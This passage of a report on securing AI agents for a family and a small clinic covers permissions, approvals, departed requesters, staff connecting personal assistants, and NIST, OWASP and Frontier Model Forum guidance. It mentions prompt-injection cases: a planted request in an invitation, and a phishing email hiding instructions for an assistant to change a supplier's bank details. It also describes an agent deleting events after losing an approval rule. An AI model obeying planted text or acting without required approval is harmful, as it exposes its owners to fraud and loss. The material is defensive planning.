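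Permanent IDs help the clinic less, because an ID identifies a channel but not the people in it. If the manager adds a visiting contractor to the staff chat, the contractor will see every answer the agent posts there from then on. The rule against patient details in group channels limits the damage, but it depends on software recognising those details, and a filter that looks for names and identifying numbers would miss "the 10:40 with the bad knee".

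### A lost "ask first" rule

A parent tells the agent to suggest old events for deletion and wait for approval. The software later shortens the conversation and drops the instruction to wait. The agent deletes five events, the limit the parent set, and the calendar tool blocks further deletions until a parent approves them. If the limit is too high, the agent may clear the whole calendar. The parents can restore it from the bin, but they might miss a match before they notice.

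The clinic requires approval for each deletion, so a forgotten instruction can't lead to an unapproved deletion unless someone has switched off the approval setting. Even then, the agent can't delete patient records. The agencies' guidance similarly says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

Neither table prevents the agent from sending an unwanted message to a family member or colleague, because those messages need no approval. An hourly limit would at least restrict how many the agent could send by mistake.

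### A job whose requester has left

The clinic's previous practice manager set up a weekly report on patient numbers, sent to her own phone. Each time the job runs, the software checks that she still works there and is still allowed to request the report. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

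If nobody closed her account, the check passes and the job continues until its 90 days are up, which could send her as many as 13 reports. Stopping jobs automatically would also stop any patient reminders she had set up. The software should therefore warn the deputy before she leaves, so that someone can take over the useful jobs.

In the family, the same check can fail completely. A father who has moved out may have a scheduled job that sends him the family's calendar every Sunday. He is still an owner, so the job passes the check. The end date limits how long this lasts, but he can renew it.

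### When family members don't trust one another

A family has no practice manager to remove people who leave. A partial remedy is to let either parent stop the agent or reduce its permissions, but require both to agree before expanding them. One parent then couldn't secretly gain access to the other's messages. A hostile parent could still switch everything off, so the agent should never be anyone's only way into the house.

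Many products have a single administrator account that can override such an arrangement. If one parent holds that account, the other should assume that the holder can read any information the agent has.

The rules in the family's table can't distinguish a worried parent from a controlling one, so the notices that protect one family can endanger another. If both parents are told of every door code, a controlling partner also learns who visits and when. Someone with a controlling partner is safer not giving a shared agent access to the door, their private messages or their location, and using a separate account and device for anything the partner shouldn't see.

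### Personal agents on the clinic's accounts

The clinic's table applies only to the clinic's agent. A receptionist who connects a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox gives a second agent access to the same patient mail, without any of these approvals. Heaton explains that Microsoft 365 lets users do this by default, with one click on a consent screen.

The manager, or the contractor who looks after the clinic's computers, can see these connections. Microsoft Entra, the identity system behind Microsoft 365, lists the permissions that each user has granted, and Google Workspace has a similar list of third-party apps. Heaton estimates that a first look takes about ten minutes. But the lists don't show an agent that uses a saved password or runs on an employee's laptop.

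Entra can block users from connecting apps, allow only low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers, or allow everything. Heaton recommends the second setting for most small firms, with a way for staff to request other apps. A clinic that chooses it shouldn't classify reading mail as low-risk. In Google Workspace, restricting Gmail also cuts off untrusted apps that staff already use, so the manager should review the list of connected apps first.

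A total ban could backfire, because staff may forward work mail to personal accounts where the clinic can't see it. Heaton suggests a short rule that personal assistants are welcome, but staff need permission before connecting them to work. Staff should also check the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments. Heaton describes a phishing email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details.

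### What the two designs cost

Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' test needed 33 seconds for a detailed request. At that rate, the parents will spend about ten hours a year on approvals if the family approves three actions a day. Twelve approvals a day at the clinic would take the practice manager about 6.6 minutes, or 27.5 hours over 250 working days. Both daily numbers are guesses, and each owner should replace them with a count from the first few weeks.

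Some legitimate requests will fail. The volunteers refused about 14% of harmless requests. At the clinic, that rate would mean one or two wrong refusals a day, though a manager who knows her own mail should do better. The software will also refuse to send a confirmation to a patient who has just changed email address, and it may hide the first invitation that a child's new school sends.

The family can't have the agent make payments or immediately open the door for a delivery. At the clinic, most replies the agent drafts at six in the morning wait until someone arrives to approve them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that granting permissions for only one task at a time makes agents less useful for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox. If the manager spends longer approving emails than she used to spend writing them, the clinic should stop using the agent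 for mail and keep it for the rota.

### How the designs compare with official and industry guidance

The US does not yet have a finished standard for agents that either owner could follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The centre that launched it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

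NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the same month, raises basic questions such as how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. It drew more than 600 responses. The programme entry for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the resulting demonstration project as planned. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would also examine how to trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the permission. The check on departed requesters needs a record of both links.

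In the meantime, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials. It warns about approval fatigue and long-lived keys, which work for whoever obtains them. Both designs use separate identities, but the owners depend on their suppliers for short-lived credentials. The post also says consumer settings are harder, because a service may not be able to tell an agent from a person who has shared a password with it. A family therefore needs the safe method to be easier than sharing a password.

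NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) separates accidents from attacks by defining an uninstructed action as one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. By that definition, the email to the staffing agency was uninstructed, but the email caused by the invoice was not. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but a clinic can also use the advice to strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

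OWASP, a community project on software security, focuses more on attackers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the project's list of ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list matches some of the five tests better than others.

| Test | Closest OWASP risk | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Planted request in an invitation | Agent goal hijack | Closely |
| Copied display name | Identity and privilege abuse | Closely |
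| Result in the wrong channel | Tool misuse | Loosely, since nobody attacks the agent |
| Lost "ask first" rule | Rogue agents | Poorly, since the agent has only lost an instruction |
| Departed requester | Identity and privilege abuse | Closely if the person exploits the old job |

A clinic that used only this list might prepare well for attacks by strangers but neglect its own agent's mistakes. OWASP's principle of "least agency" helps with both. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains the principle as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The family applies this by not letting its agent make payments.

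The Frontier Model Forum's brief is closest to the two designs. It recommends enforcing limits outside the model, where planted text can't override them, and suggests letting the agent send mail only to approved recipients. But it leaves owners to weigh security against usefulness, and doesn't settle what to do when two owners disagree.

### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services and users. The table adapts that division to the family and the clinic.

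| Party | Main duties | In the family | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the model resist planted requests; build approval and a stop button outside it | The agent's maker | The agent's maker |
| Service provider | Offer narrow permissions, reliable sender IDs, logs and notices | Calendar, chat and lock companies | Mail, chat and calendar companies |
| Administrator | Set permissions, review jobs, remove people who leave, respond to incidents | Both parents | Practice manager, with a deputy and the IT contractor |
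| User | Make requests in the agreed channel, read approval requests, report surprises | Parents and children | All staff |

An owner can't make up for a missing feature by being careful. If the lock company sends notices to only one account, the second parent won't see them. The best time to find this out is before buying, by asking the supplier how to enforce each row of the table.

Developers and service providers should do more of the security work for homes than for clinics. A practice manager can reasonably spend an afternoon on settings and pay a contractor to check them, while most parents will keep the defaults. A lock that requires confirmation for every new code by default would protect more families than a guide to turning confirmation on.

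The agencies also advise organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's errors. At the clinic, that means naming the person who will stop the agent, tell affected patients and decide when it can run again. The receptionist whose request led to the mistake shouldn't have that job by default, because she doesn't control the agent's permissions or the software that enforces them.
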